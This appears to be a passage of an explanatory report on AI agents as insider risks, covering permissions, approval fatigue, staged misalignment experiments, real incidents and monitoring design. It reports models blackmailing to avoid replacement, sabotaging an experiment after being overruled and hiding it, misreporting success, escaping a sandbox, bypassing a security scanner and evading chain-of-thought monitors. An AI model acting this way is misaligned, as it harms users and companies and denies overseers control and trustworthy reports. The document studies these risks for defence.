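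Tokens can have short lifetimes without interrupting anyone, because the assistant's software can renew them automatically. But it can also do so after the assistant has started to do something harmful, so a short lifetime protects mainly against theft. Giving a token narrow permissions limits both what a thief could do with it and what the assistant itself can do.

Narrow tokens cause more interruptions. If one of the contracts refers to a price list in a fourth folder, the assistant has to ask for access. If the employee is at lunch, the comparison may wait for an hour. South describes an existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that can send the request to the employee's phone while the assistant continues with other work. This shortens the delay, but she still has to decide whether to grant access.

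Suppose the employee gets 60 such requests a day and should refuse one in every 1,000. She would see a harmful request about once every 17 working days. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.9% of the time. Reading the requests carefully, at ten seconds each, would take ten minutes a day and interrupt her other work. Any harm she prevented might have fallen on a different department. For these reasons, she might understandably turn the prompts off.

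NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" automatically. It compares this habit to a known attack on login systems, in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until he approves one. A log entry of an employee's approval is then weak evidence that she understood the action. If she was already approving everything, turning the prompts off removes little protection, although the company may wrongly believe it has lost a careful reviewer.

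Prompts can also lead people to disclose credentials. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool server request more information from the user during a task. If an employee enters her password in response to such a request, the assistant may be able to act as her with all her permissions. NIST notes that the MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

A better approach is to ask the user to approve a whole task. NIST mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a user approves in advance. The purchasing employee could select the three contract folders at the start, and the assistant could then read them without asking. It would still ask before opening a fourth folder or sending a document outside the company. With fewer requests, the employee would be more likely to read each one.

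Advance approval is also difficult, because people have to guess what the assistant will need. South notes that this conflicts with least privilege, since a flexible agent might need many things. The experiment with user-written rules described earlier supports this concern. The company could set the limits for common tasks itself and leave employees to approve only the exceptions.

Running an assistant without approval prompts can be reasonable if it has little access. If its token only allows it to read three folders, and it cannot send data outside the company, it might still produce a bad comparison. If it runs under the employee's session, it could delete anything she can delete in 500 folders, and the deletions would be logged under her name.

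## When an assistant acts outside its scope

An employee can limit an assistant to three folders, but the assistant can still do things there that she doesn't want. Permissions determine what it can open and change, while whether it should make a particular change depends on the task.

### Permitted, instructed and intended

An assistant's scope in a task has three layers: what its permissions allow, what the user told it to do, and what the task was for. An administrator usually sets the permissions, and the user gives the instruction but often doesn't state the purpose.

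In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harmless requests where these layers differ. In one scenario, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth is called ".env.old", which makes it look out of date, but it holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted it.

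| Action | Do the permissions allow it? | Did the user ask for it? | Does it serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of the credentials | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Change a setting so that temporary files go elsewhere in future | Yes | No | Probably |
| Tidy a locked folder as well | No | No | Possibly |

If an assistant tries to open a locked folder, the computer blocks the request. Actions that the permissions allow but the user didn't want, such as deleting a file of credentials, are harder to deal with. The computer carries out the deletion, and the log shows an authorised account removing a file from a folder it was working in. An investigator would have to know what the file contained to see anything wrong.

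An assistant is useful partly because it fills gaps in its instructions, though it can fill them badly. A company therefore can't solve this by forbidding everything the user didn't mention. For example, nobody asked for the new setting in the third row, but most developers would welcome it.

Qu and colleagues define *A* as the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. They call an action "overeager" if it is outside *A* and either changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive, such as saved keys. Implicit authorisation is difficult to determine. The researchers decided in advance which actions would break the limits in each test scenario, and they acknowledge that their method works only where someone can do this. Office workers don't list the forbidden actions before asking an assistant to tidy a folder.

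### Four possible causes

An assistant might delete the credentials file for any of four reasons.

- **Error.** It misreads the list of files and takes this one for a temporary file.
- **Over-eagerness.** It identifies the file as an old backup of credentials and deletes it anyway, because an emptier folder looks like a more complete job.
- **Injected text.** Another file in the folder, downloaded from the web, contains a line telling the reader to delete anything that begins with ".env".
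- **Misalignment.** The company plans to replace the model, the replacement needs these credentials, and the model deletes them to prevent the change.

The log shows the same deletion whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. Clearer file names might prevent a mistaken deletion. Requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything would help with over-eagerness. After a prompt injection, the security team has to find the planted instruction and anything else it affected. None of these would be enough if the model's aim conflicted with the company's.

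Investigators can test some explanations by rerunning the task with one thing changed. For example, if an assistant's deletions stop once someone removes a downloaded file, injected text is the likely cause. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also consider what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done and what it wrote in its reasoning before acting. They treat that reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the action.

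The boundary between over-eagerness and misalignment is disputed. Over-eagerness fits a broad definition of misalignment, since no developer intends an agent to delete live credentials. The distinction is still useful because clearer limits from the user are likely to help with an agent that goes too far with the user's task, but not with one that works against the user.

### Experiments on conflicting goals

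In the best-known experiments on misaligned agents, Lynch and other researchers put models in simulated companies in 2025. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, and others took part in corporate espionage. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) uses a similar set-up. An agent called Alex can read a company's email, from which it learns that the chief executive is having an affair and that another executive plans to replace Alex with a different model. Alex can use this ordinary access to email for blackmail. A second model then classifies Alex's actions, ignoring its private reasoning, as blackmail, other coercion, compliance, refusal or a report through legitimate channels.

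The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained their models to behave differently. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, examined why the company's own Claude 4 models blackmailed people in these tests. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chats without tools, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI.

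They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three staged tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding explanations of the values behind the behaviour to the examples reduced it to about 3%. A set of examples in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of staged conflicts 28 times as large.

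Training a model on situations close to the test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low score on the 2025 scenario is therefore weak evidence about how a 2026 model will behave in other situations.

Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios for their 2026 study. An auditing model plays the people and systems around the agent, and another model classifies what the agent did. Each agent goes through a scenario 20 times. In one scenario, a research agent has objected to an experiment at a fictional AI project, and the project lead has overruled it. The agent could refuse to continue, but Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of the runs where it hid its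 actions, it made the experiment ineffective and reported success. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, once.

Open interference was much more common. Each of these 11 models blocked or changed the experiment without authorisation, and told the team it had done so, in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. This is still outside an agent's scope, but the team knows what to reverse.

In another scenario, an agent finds a misleading safety claim in its company's published material. The agent sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. In an earlier version, however, Claude Opus 4.5 found its outside channels blocked and turned to a hesitant employee. It gave her evidence, told her she didn't have to act, and helped draft the question she posted to researchers at other companies. The agent had permission to message her, and many of the messages were reasonable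 on their own. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automatic way to score this pattern. The agent's concern was legitimate, but company leaders had told it to drop the matter.

Sometimes the user acts improperly. In a third scenario, a founder closing his company asks an agent on his laptop to alter records of a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In at least one other run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The agent is permitted and instructed to alter the records, but whether this serves the task's purpose depends on whether the agent works for the founder or the company. An employer can specify which in the agent's standing instructions. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should refuse to help but take no action against the user.

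Their clearest evidence about motive comes from a simpler experiment. The researchers gave models 18 transcripts in which an assistant refuses its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the assistant had complied. The correct answer was always no. They varied only a sentence about how a developer would use the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of 90 attempts when a correct answer would train future models not to refuse, and in 3.3% when a wrong answer would do so. Misreading can't explain the difference, because the transcripts were the same in both cases.

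Even with an option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave wrong answers in 16.7% of attempts. Models from other developers generally did better. The comparison may be unfair to Claude models, because all the transcripts showed a Claude model refusing to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and Claude models often treat these as moral issues.

### What staged scenarios cannot show

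These rates don't estimate how often an assistant misbehaves at work. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to produce them in particular models. A low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that would affect that model. Even in the exact scenario tested, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

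Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good score can partly reflect that recognition. Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three staged scenarios because the model often identified them as tests, according to a passage quoted on Willison's blog (2025). Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

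A bad score could also be misleading if the model recognises an obvious test and treats it as fiction. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that the research scenario might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to settle the question.

### Experiments on over-eager agents

Overeagerness is easier to study because it can occur without conflict or temptation. Qu and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios and recorded about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. They used fixed rules to check whether the agent had crossed a limit, for example by deleting a particular file. *SNARE* (2026), a second set of tests, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs, although its scenarios were also designed to produce it.

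Qu and colleagues first ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with two versions of each request, one that stated what the agent had permission to do and one that did not. Without the statement, the rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. Including the statement is a simple precaution for employers, but the researchers regard it as a problem for testing, because the agent can match its actions to the stated permissions without working out the limits for itself.

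The precaution may be less effective than these figures suggest. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A user also has to think of a limit before stating it, and the person who forgot what was in ".env.old" wouldn't have mentioned it.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed a limit in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although its rates leave out runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. A company choosing an agent should still test the whole product, since a model's good result in one product may not carry over to another.

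These rates may be somewhat too high. A person checked a sample of 50 runs and found that only 76% of those the rules had flagged were real violations. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was among the most frequently flagged in most of the less cautious combinations of product and model.

### When each agent stays within its limits

A group of agents can break a rule even when each agent follows its own rules. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied this by testing 10 models in each of five simulated office workflows, for a total of 1,158 runs. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which sells software for building agents.

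In the first workflow, several customer service agents could compensate the same customer. Suppose the company caps compensation at $40 per customer each quarter. A support agent pays $25, and a retention agent, whose job is to keep customers from leaving, later pays $20. Each payment is within that agent's own limit, but the $45 total exceeds the shared cap. Payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78.3%). The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform.

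In another workflow, an employee asked one agent for information, and that agent passed the request to a specialist agent with wider access. The employee received restricted information in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could check what the employee was allowed to see but never did. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the request was handled under an agent's authority instead of the employee's.

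The remaining workflows showed less obvious failures. In one, the final email to a customer misstated whether the company had approved a discount, or whether anyone had submitted it for approval, in 25.3% of runs. In another, the agents sent a contract away from the reviewer who had the relevant policy in 62.1% of runs. In the fifth, agents investigating an incident falsely blamed a supplier in 1.7% of runs when an intern suggested it, and in 20% when a vice-president with power over them suggested it.

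Ma and colleagues designed these workflows to make such failures visible, so the failure rates may not apply to real companies. But the repairs show that a company can prevent some out-of-scope actions by changing the workflow, without replacing the model. When the system passed the employee's permissions along with her request, it disclosed no restricted information in 20 new runs and still answered every request. After repairs to all five workflows, the original failures occurred in 3 of 100 runs. However, the researchers tested each repair with only one model, and new audits found 30 other possible problems.

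### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in detail how an agent acted outside its scope during internal use at the company. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work unattended for very long periods, and was using it on a limited scale, with monitoring.

In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public code host. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox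 and then posted the work publicly.

Earlier models had stopped trying to submit when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the new submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

This action was clearly out of scope because it broke both the sandbox's limits and a direct instruction. Its cause is less certain. The contest's text acted like a prompt injection, although nobody had planted it to mislead the model. But the model also spent an hour looking for a way out, which looks more like over-eagerness.

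In another task, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then found a way past the scanner, and it said openly that this was its aim, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

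OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a few of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, a computing resource had disappeared, and the model logged in to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, then tried and failed to log in to colleagues' machines. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

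OpenAI's severity rating depends partly on luck and on other controls. The model's attempts to access colleagues' machines did little harm because it couldn't get in. A security team would probably take the same attempts by an employee seriously, even if they all failed.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, when it published the account, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted, how many tasks it replayed or what share of the unwanted actions the monitor caught. It notes that the replays couldn't reproduce the original conditions exactly.

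Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the account. But he argues that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them, and that this won't work as models become more capable. He also doubts that forgotten instructions were the main problem. The scanner incident supports this doubt, since the model's output included a statement that it was getting around a control. OpenAI retrained the model as well as monitoring it, but without figures for attempts before and after, nobody outside the company can tell how much the tendency changed.

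### Cases at other organisations

Ordinary companies have had simpler and more destructive incidents. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, according to Qu and colleagues. They also report that in the 2026 PocketOS case described earlier, the agent deleted both the company's database and the backup stored on the same volume. Both agents already had enough access to delete the data, so neither needed to defeat a security control. Backups that the agents' credentials couldn't access would have limited the damage, whatever caused the deletions.

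In June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that the agent probably didn't access personal medical information. She also mentions a more serious incident in July, when agents escaped from a test with reduced safeguards and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

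The closest real case to the blackmail experiments involved an agent known as MJ Rathbun. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected the change. Lynch and colleagues report that the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. A permission to publish posts would have allowed this attack as well as an ordinary project update.

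### The Trellix survey

Individual cases don't show how common such incidents are. The largest recent figures come from Trellix, a security vendor that sells AI-based protection. In August and September 2026, an outside agency commissioned by Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* ("New Study").

Pogorelec reports that 95% of the companies had an insider incident involving an AI agent or other autonomous system in the past year. Among the 587 companies with any insider incident, such systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average. Careless or accidental acts by people accounted for 43%, and deliberate abuse for 29%.

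The 95% figure counts companies with at least one incident of any size, so it doesn't measure how severe the incidents were or how many each company had. A company whose assistant sent a harmless document to the wrong mailing list would count the same as one that lost its customer database. Since 98% of the companies reported some kind of insider incident, the survey's threshold for an incident may have been quite low.

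The 28% figure is more informative, but it can also be misleading. Suppose one company had two incidents, one involving AI, and another had 100, six involving AI. The companies' shares are 50% and 6%, which average 28%, but AI was involved in only 7 of the 102 incidents, or about 7%. If Trellix averaged the companies' percentages this way, companies with few incidents could have a large effect on the result.

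Respondents also had to categorise each incident. If a careless employee gives an agent too much access and it deletes a folder, one security chief might blame the employee and another the agent. The share attributed to AI was 20% in Saudi Arabia. In the United Arab Emirates it was 29%, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026). With only 40 respondents in each country, a few answers could account for much of this difference.

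In the full survey, 63% of respondents lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI, 68% said their policies didn't address AI risks very well, and 52% had not yet implemented an insider-risk strategy. In addition, 79% said AI made incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Among the security chiefs, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown, and 69% worried about their own liability.

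Survey answers about whether AI agents count as an insider risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Trellix's survey, 78% of respondents included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reports that in a survey for DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, only 19% classed AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. A security chief could give both answers without contradiction, because an insider-risk programme can cover agents but treat them differently from staff.

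Estimates of response time differ even more. Trellix's respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, while DTEX reported an average of 67 days to contain one. The surveys covered different companies, and "respond" may mean only that someone began work on the incident. A company can disable an agent's account within 15 hours and still be working out weeks later which records the agent changed.

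## How monitoring an assistant differs from monitoring an employee

Most large companies already monitor how employees use their access. They can apply some of the same methods to AI assistants, but others work less well on software.

### How organisations monitor employees

Monitoring starts with activity logs, such as records of log-ins, opened files and sent email. Organisations keep many of these logs for other reasons, such as finding faults. Some employers also install software that records screens or keystrokes, which reveals more but also captures passwords and private messages. An analyst needs the records in one place to see that the same person opened a customer file at 9:02 and attached it to a private email at 9:05.

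No team can read all the logs, so software compares each account with its behavioural baseline. Suppose an engineer downloads an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number normally varies) of 8. If she downloads 60 files one day, that is (60 − 20) / 8 = 5 standard deviations above her average. Software that raises an alert above three standard deviations would flag any day with more than 44 files. She could stay below that limit by taking 40 files every day, and after a few weeks her baseline would rise.

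The software can also compare an employee with colleagues in similar jobs. An accountant might trigger an alert by downloading 400 files at the end of a quarter, far more than usual for her, but the alert is less urgent if every accountant does the same that week. Peer comparison is less useful for someone with a unique job, and it can't detect a bad habit that the whole team shares.

HR records can change how an analyst interprets a large download, for example if the employee has just resigned to join a competitor. Such information is weak evidence, because most people who resign steal nothing, and using it can be unfair to someone who has recently complained or been ill. A company should therefore limit which facts HR passes on and who receives them.

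Monitoring can also deter people, which is one purpose of the American warning banners described earlier. Deterrence depends on people believing that someone will act on the records, and it does little to prevent accidents.

The law limits how far employers can monitor employees. European Union data protection law requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring and to collect no more than that reason requires. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer whose employer had read his messages to his brother and fiancée on an account he had opened for work. Romania's courts had failed to establish whether the employer had warned him in advance. German employers generally need the agreement of the works council, an elected staff body, before introducing technology that can monitor employees. American law gives employers more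 freedom to monitor their own systems, although New York requires them to give new staff written notice of monitoring.

### Baselines, speed and working hours

An employee's work usually changes slowly, but a general-purpose assistant's activity depends on the latest request. It may read three contracts on Monday and 4,000 support tickets on Tuesday because a manager asked for a summary of complaints. A baseline of its normal activity would either trigger an alert on Tuesday or be so broad that it missed a theft. The supplier can also change the model overnight, and the new version may open more files for the same request.

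Agents with one narrow job are an exception. The build-repair agent in the earlier example contacts the same few systems every time, so a request to the payroll system would stand out more than the same request from most employees. A company can get some of this benefit with a general assistant by keeping a separate baseline for each type of task.

An employee who copies 5,000 documents by hand may need several evenings, and a weekly report might catch him before he finishes. An agent that opens two documents a second needs about 42 minutes. Monitoring can therefore prevent the loss only if it runs while the agent is working. High speed is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, because the company bought the agent to work quickly.

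Unusual hours are a useful clue when monitoring employees. If a purchasing clerk's account opens contracts at three in the morning, someone may have stolen her password. An agent that prepares a nightly report works at that hour every day, so the time alone isn't suspicious. The main problem with its night work is that the people who review alerts may be asleep.

### Attribution, motive and deterrence

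If an assistant works through an employee's session, the log may name only the employee. Giving the assistant a separate identity solves only part of the problem. The vendor DTEX distinguishes four combinations. A dishonest employee may use a manipulated agent or a harmless one. An honest employee may use an agent that has followed planted text, or a harmless agent that has too much access. The file server's log could look the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator also needs the employee's request and the material the agent read.

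An inquiry into an employee normally considers motives, such as debts or a grievance. In the experiments described earlier, models acted to avoid replacement or to influence how a developer trained later models, so DTEX's claim that agents "do not form grievance or intent" is too confident. Investigators can't look for a model's motive in HR files, but they can check for a new model version, a new connector or conflicting instructions. Any of these might warn of trouble, as a resignation letter does with an employee.

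Deterrence doesn't carry over simply from employees to assistants. An administrator can tell an assistant that the company monitors it, but the warning is only more text for the model to process, and the company has to test its effect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how a test works). These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is surprising because one might expect them to behave best when they recognise that they are being tested.

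### Where an assistant is easier to watch

Much of what an employee does leaves no trace in company systems, such as photographing a screen or describing a product plan to a friend. An assistant can act only through software, so a company can in principle record every request, tool call and result. The company may still miss steps that happen at a supplier, but it will usually have a fuller record of what an assistant did than of what an employee did.

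An assistant has no private life to protect, but its logs record the work of the employee using it. They may contain her unfinished drafts, the questions she was embarrassed to ask a colleague and how long she took to respond to each answer. If she asked for help with a request for medical leave, they contain health information too. A company that monitors only the assistant may be monitoring its staff in more detail than before, and the legal limits on employee monitoring can apply.

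The company could let software review full sessions but show an analyst only the passages that caused an alert. It could also delete ordinary sessions after a fixed period and forbid managers to use them in performance reviews. But an investigator may later need a session that the company has deleted.

An investigator can also rerun a real session from any step by restoring the original text. If the model deletes the same file in 40 of 100 runs, the original deletion was probably not a fluke.

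To replay a session with tools, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, based on a copy of the code and the calls recorded in the original session. This lets the agent take a different path without affecting a live system. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, which may change the agent's behaviour. The original record is therefore still the best evidence of what the agent did, while a replay shows what the model tends to do in a similar situation.

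### One fault in many copies

Agents that run on the same model can act together as well as share a flaw. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that the July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI agents. It says the agents were finding out how to cheat in an evaluation without getting caught.

Peer comparison can fail when agents share a flaw. If a new model version makes every copy read salary files unnecessarily, each copy looks normal beside the others. The security team would do better to compare the new version with the old one on the same recorded tasks. A shared fault also has an advantage, because one alert can lead the team to search every copy's logs, and one repair may fix them all.

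DTEX says machine identities outnumber human ones by 82 to 1, and that 42% of machine identities have privileged or sensitive access. These include ordinary service accounts, so the ratio doesn't show how many AI agents a typical company has. But even a few agents can produce more sessions than a security team could read, so the review has to be automated.

### Judging the whole trajectory

The simplest automatic review applies a rule to each step, such as "block any command that deletes a database". Such rules are fast and take little compute. They work well for actions that are almost never acceptable, but many other actions are acceptable in one task and harmful in another.

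Suppose an assistant exports last quarter's refunds to a spreadsheet and emails it to the company's accounting firm. If the finance manager asked it to send the refunds to the firm, it has done its job. If she only asked for the total, it has disclosed customer data for no reason. A rule against sending spreadsheets outside the company would block both emails, and a rule that allows messages to approved firms would let both through. A reviewer has to compare the assistant's actions with the request to tell the two cases apart.

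Harm can also come from a missing step. An agent may be allowed to pay invoices only after checking that a manager has approved them. If it skips the check, every step in the log is still individually permitted, so a rule applied to one step at a time will not flag anything.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to update a program's tests. It couldn't convert one test, so it deleted it and then reported that it had converted the tests. Developers often delete old tests and agents routinely post cheerful summaries, so the problem is visible only to someone who compares the deletion with the summary.

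Zhang works at Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents. She and her colleagues had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions. For each behaviour, they gave the model a definition, a procedure for recognising it and worked examples from sessions they had checked by hand. The model recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to a live product.

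In a public collection of sessions called SWE-chat, the judge found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Zhang cautions against comparing models because each one worked on different tasks, and the same caution applies to comparing the two sets of sessions. The gap between them is a good reason for a company to measure its own agents instead of relying on a published rate.

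Users' reactions are also useful evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find and diagnose misbehaviour from these reactions. A user who writes "I told you not to touch that file" has identified an out-of-scope action without the security team having to search for it. This method misses harm that the user doesn't notice or is happy with, such as when the assistant uses a colleague's password to produce a report the user wanted.

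Whole-trajectory review takes a lot of compute when sessions are long, and it can miss a task that an agent spreads across several sessions that each look harmless. The judge also has access only to what the user typed, so it may raise a false alarm if the finance manager agreed by phone that the auditors could have the spreadsheet. Because the judge is also a language model, text that an outsider planted to mislead the agent might mislead the judge too.

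### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can use this reasoning to tell whether an agent deleted a test because it was obsolete or to hide a failure. The reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In some of Zhang's cases, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it anyway.

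*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model's reasoning can be inadequate for monitoring. The model may leave out relevant information, or include it in a form the monitor can't interpret. An omission doesn't matter if the monitor can fill it in. For example, a monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can follow a long multiplication even if the model doesn't write down that step.

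One way OpenAI researchers test whether a monitor can detect what influenced a model's answer is to change one thing and compare the results. They might give the model the same problem 30 times without a hint and 30 times with a hint that points to a wrong answer. Suppose the hint raises the rate of that answer from 10% to 60%. The hint then accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points, or about 83% of those answers. If a monitor that reads the reasoning detects the hint's influence in far fewer than 83% of them, either the reasoning is incomplete or the monitor is failing to interpret it correctly.

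Chance can distort this kind of test. With only 30 runs of each version, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect about half the time. Guan and colleagues therefore use some of the runs to decide whether the hint has a real effect and the rest to measure how well the monitor does. Before this correction, a model's reasoning seemed to become less informative during training in one test, but the decline was mostly noise.

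If developers lower a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to misbehave without writing about it. OpenAI has seen this happen, according to NDTV Profit. When a monitor flags an example during training, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example. The model may still be rewarded for the misconduct, but OpenAI has accepted that risk to keep the reasoning useful to its monitors.

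The newest evidence is OpenAI's finding, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects that such monitoring already has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, but he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A company should treat incriminating reasoning as strong evidence of misconduct, but innocent reasoning as only weak evidence that there was none. It may also lack the full reasoning, because some suppliers show customers only a summary.

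### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's assistants complete 1,000,000 sessions in a year, and 100 of them go out of scope. A monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is true.

The general formula uses *p* for the share of sessions that are out of scope, *d* for the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* for the share of ordinary sessions that it wrongly flags:

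Share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A better detection rate would barely increase the share of alerts that are true. If the monitor caught all 100 out-of-scope sessions, that share would rise from 0.9% to 1%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise it to about 8%.

The company can also add a second review. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones.

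| | Out-of-scope sessions | Ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after the second review | about 86 | about 200 |

About 30% of the remaining alerts are true. At ten minutes each, they take an analyst about 48 hours to review, compared with about 1,680 hours, or roughly a working year, for the original alerts. However, the two reviews together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 out-of-scope sessions.

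This result depends on the second review being independent of the first. If both use the same model and the same transcript, the second may repeat the first's mistakes. A second review that kept half the false alerts would leave about 5,000. Checking different evidence is more useful than reviewing the same transcript again, so the second review might use network logs to see whether any data left the company.

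False alerts are also a smaller problem when misconduct is more common. If 2% of sessions were out of scope, close to the rates in the SWE-chat sessions, the first monitor would produce 18,000 true alerts and 9,800 false ones. The agents' misconduct would then be a much more serious problem for the company than the false alerts.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, meaning attempts to earn credit for a task by exploiting its scoring. The models also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the alerts were correct. That share would be lower in ordinary office sessions if they contained less misconduct than the study's logs.

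OpenAI's earlier system for monitoring its coding agents raised far fewer alerts. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports about 1,000 moderate alerts, and none at the highest level, from tens of millions of trajectories over five months. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests. The rate was at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, which a small team could handle. But a monitor that misses a lot can also have a low alert rate, and these figures don't show how much OpenAI's monitor missed.

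### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system that passes suspicious activity through several reviews. OpenAI expanded the system after the Hugging Face attack, which began in evaluations where the company's misalignment monitors were switched off, according to Diario TI (2026). The results below are OpenAI's own.

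| Review | What it examines | When it runs | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | First, on much of the traffic | Flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest go to the next review |
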